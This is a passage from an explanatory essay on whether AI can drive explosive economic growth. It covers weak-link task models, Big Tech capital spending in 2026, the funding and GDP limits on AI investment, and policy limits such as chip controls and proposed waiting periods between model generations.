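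### Tasks that hold back the rest

Many economists expect growth to speed up only slowly, because production depends on essential tasks that machines can't do, which they call weak links. In the standard example, a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the rest of the shuttle worked. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019, arguing that weak links could limit growth even if AI did most tasks.

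Computers already provide a test of this. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. US growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970, knowing how cheap computing would become, would have predicted such ordinary growth.

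Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for what happens if machines do some tasks at no cost and nothing else improves:

output gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of total costs that the free tasks accounted for before they became free. σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, whereas earlier it was between labour and computing power. If σ is below 1, every task is essential.

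The table shows the gain if tasks making up 90 per cent of costs become free. The last column, which is not Jones and Tonetti's calculation, assumes that all the people and equipment from the free tasks move to the remaining ones and work equally well there.

| σ | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
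| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Economists often summarise this argument by saying that if tasks that make up 90 per cent of costs become free, output rises at most tenfold. That is right if σ is no higher than 0.5 and nobody moves to other tasks, or if tasks can't replace each other at all and everyone moves. Binder's estimate that production could grow 20-fold while people still did one task in 20 is based on the second case. The actual increase is probably between the two columns, and closer to the last one over decades, as people retrain.

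Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their main results. At that value, doing all of today's software work for free would add less than 1 per cent to US output. Doing all cognitive work for free, which they take to be a third of the economy, would add about 18 per cent.

They also simulate growth when automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. In the first simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3 per cent of them. A long stretch of slow growth would therefore be weak evidence of whether an explosion was coming.

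Their historical figures are also evidence against the 13 per cent threshold. They estimate that the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, while the share of income going to owners of capital rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. If the tasks were equally important and could replace each other as easily as Davidson and colleagues assume, capital's share of income should have risen about as much as machines' share of tasks.

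Jones and Tonetti's measure of automation is the weak point. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over each year, and they call this a heroic measurement. If the true rate of automation were half what they measured, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary.

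### If nothing is left for people to do

The weak-links argument assumes that some essential tasks cannot be automated. If machines could do all of them, s would be 1 and the formula would no longer give a limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) and Jones and Tonetti accept that this could produce explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of economic models that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if people still did the research, because machines could then replicate. They are less sure that automating research alone would be enough.

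The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tasks will remain, and for how long. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the difference between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies largely to weak links. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth is 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts at least 30 per cent, mainly because they expect automation to come sooner than Jones allows.

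Physical work may take longest to automate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that AI needs ten million times as much computing power for physical work as for cognitive work. In his example, computing power grows by only 22 per cent a year, and AI can do all cognitive work after about 12 years and all physical work after about 92. If computing power instead grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate, the same calculation gives 2 years for cognitive work and 15 for physical work. If machines could not do some essential physical task, no amount of computing power would complete the automation.

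Weak links matter much more for runaway growth than for ending a plateau. An 18 per cent gain in US output would be worth more than $5 trillion a year, several times what the largest technology companies now invest. Even part of that could fund a large expansion of a stalled AI industry. But the industry would first have to automate all cognitive work, and AI capability might plateau before then.

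### Who is paying in late 2026

In October 2026 Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported four technology companies' capital spending plans for that year. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion would be about 80 per cent more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for 2025.

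The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow, meaning their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover their spending on buildings and equipment. The $3 trillion is Bloomberg's count of future commitments by those four companies and Oracle, and it includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

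Suppose, as a rough guide, that the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 per cent return. To recover one year's spending of $740 billion, the companies would have to bring in about $195 billion a year for five years. If they kept spending at that rate, they would eventually need almost $1 trillion a year. The real figure is probably lower, because buildings last longer than five years and some of the money isn't for AI.

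Executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. The same gain across the US economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year, would be worth about $240 billion. That would cover one year's investment only if AI companies captured most of it, and they usually capture much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that chatbots are worth much more to their users than they earn for the companies that make them.

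National statistics don't yet show that AI is paying for itself. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in November 2026, reports that output per hour grew 2.1 per cent over the year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, but Axios attributed part of the upward revision to that figure to business investment driven by AI. Building a data centre adds to output straight away, even if the data centre is never put to good use.

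Most of the money for AI laboratories comes from investors who expect future profits, not from current revenue, so the loop can run before AI has earned anything. But investors might withdraw if AI stopped improving, just when laboratories needed money to find a way past the plateau. Laboratories would then buy less computing, which would slow progress and reduce investment further.

A plateau could also help with funding. Customers would keep finding uses for existing models, and companies could make money from them without training an expensive replacement every few months. If revenue held up, the most profitable companies could pay for the next round themselves. Cunningham and colleagues would like data on how laboratories' financing costs change with the capability of their models. Such data would help show which effect is stronger.

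### When investment outgrows the economy

Spending on AI can't grow by 80 per cent a year for long. The four companies' planned spending equals about 2.5 per cent of US output, although some of it is abroad. If it kept growing at that pace while the economy grew by 5 per cent a year in dollars, it would pass 10 per cent of output in about two and a half years and exceed all of it in about seven. World output is roughly four times as large, so spending would take less than three years longer to reach the same shares of it.

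The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem running out of GDP. Once AI's share of the economy stopped rising, spending on AI could grow only as fast as the economy. With chips giving 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, computing power would double every 18 months instead of every seven months, so progress would slow even if the technology had no problems.

Investment in AI could double every year without taking a larger share of the economy if machines also doubled the economy every year. But that kind of growth requires AI that can do nearly every job, and investors have to keep paying until it exists. On these figures, they have perhaps three to five years before the growth in spending has to slow sharply. If AI automated a lot of valuable work in that time, the loop could continue. If AI reached a plateau first, the money might run out before the machines began to pay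 for themselves.

### Limits that people choose

People can also stop the expansion on purpose, most easily where it depends on large facilities that stay in one place. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, about a ninth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. So far, opposition has probably affected where companies build more than how much. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues warn that small delays in putting models to use would slow revenue and therefore purchases of more computing.

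Controls on chips can slow a country much more. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. The controls might do little to slow AI worldwide, because companies elsewhere could buy the chips instead.

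Some proposed limits would apply directly to AI that builds its successors. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

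Such a wait would have its greatest effect when the loop was fastest. The table uses a wait of 75 days.

| Length of one round without the wait | Rounds a year without the wait | Rounds a year with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 day | 365 | 4.8 |

AI could never complete five rounds a year, however fast it worked. Under Ord's theorem, that limit would rule out a singularity, but growth could still be very fast. Developers might also avoid the wait by building many models, each only slightly stronger than the last, so the rule would have to count their combined improvement.

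Ord lists other possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. A limit of 10 per cent a month would allow at most about a threefold rise in a year, but it would need an agreed scale of capability, which doesn't exist. Pauses at a few fixed levels would be easier to define, though they would only delay the loop, not slow it permanently.

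Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour. Amodei's rules were still a proposal in early December 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think political barriers now deserve more weight, because the Trump administration reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model despite its earlier hands-off approach.

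A plateau caused by law would last until governments changed the rules or companies moved somewhere with weaker ones. Rivalry between countries makes both more likely, and countries would find it hard to verify that a rival is also holding back when much of the work happens inside the rival's laboratories.

AI capability could also jump when a legal plateau ends. If a law limited the size of training runs but let companies keep buying chips and doing research, they would build up unused capacity. After a year at the recent rate of growth, the world would have 3.3 times as much computing power, along with a year of improvements in algorithms. Companies could use both as soon as the limit ended. Raising the limit gradually would avoid much of that jump.
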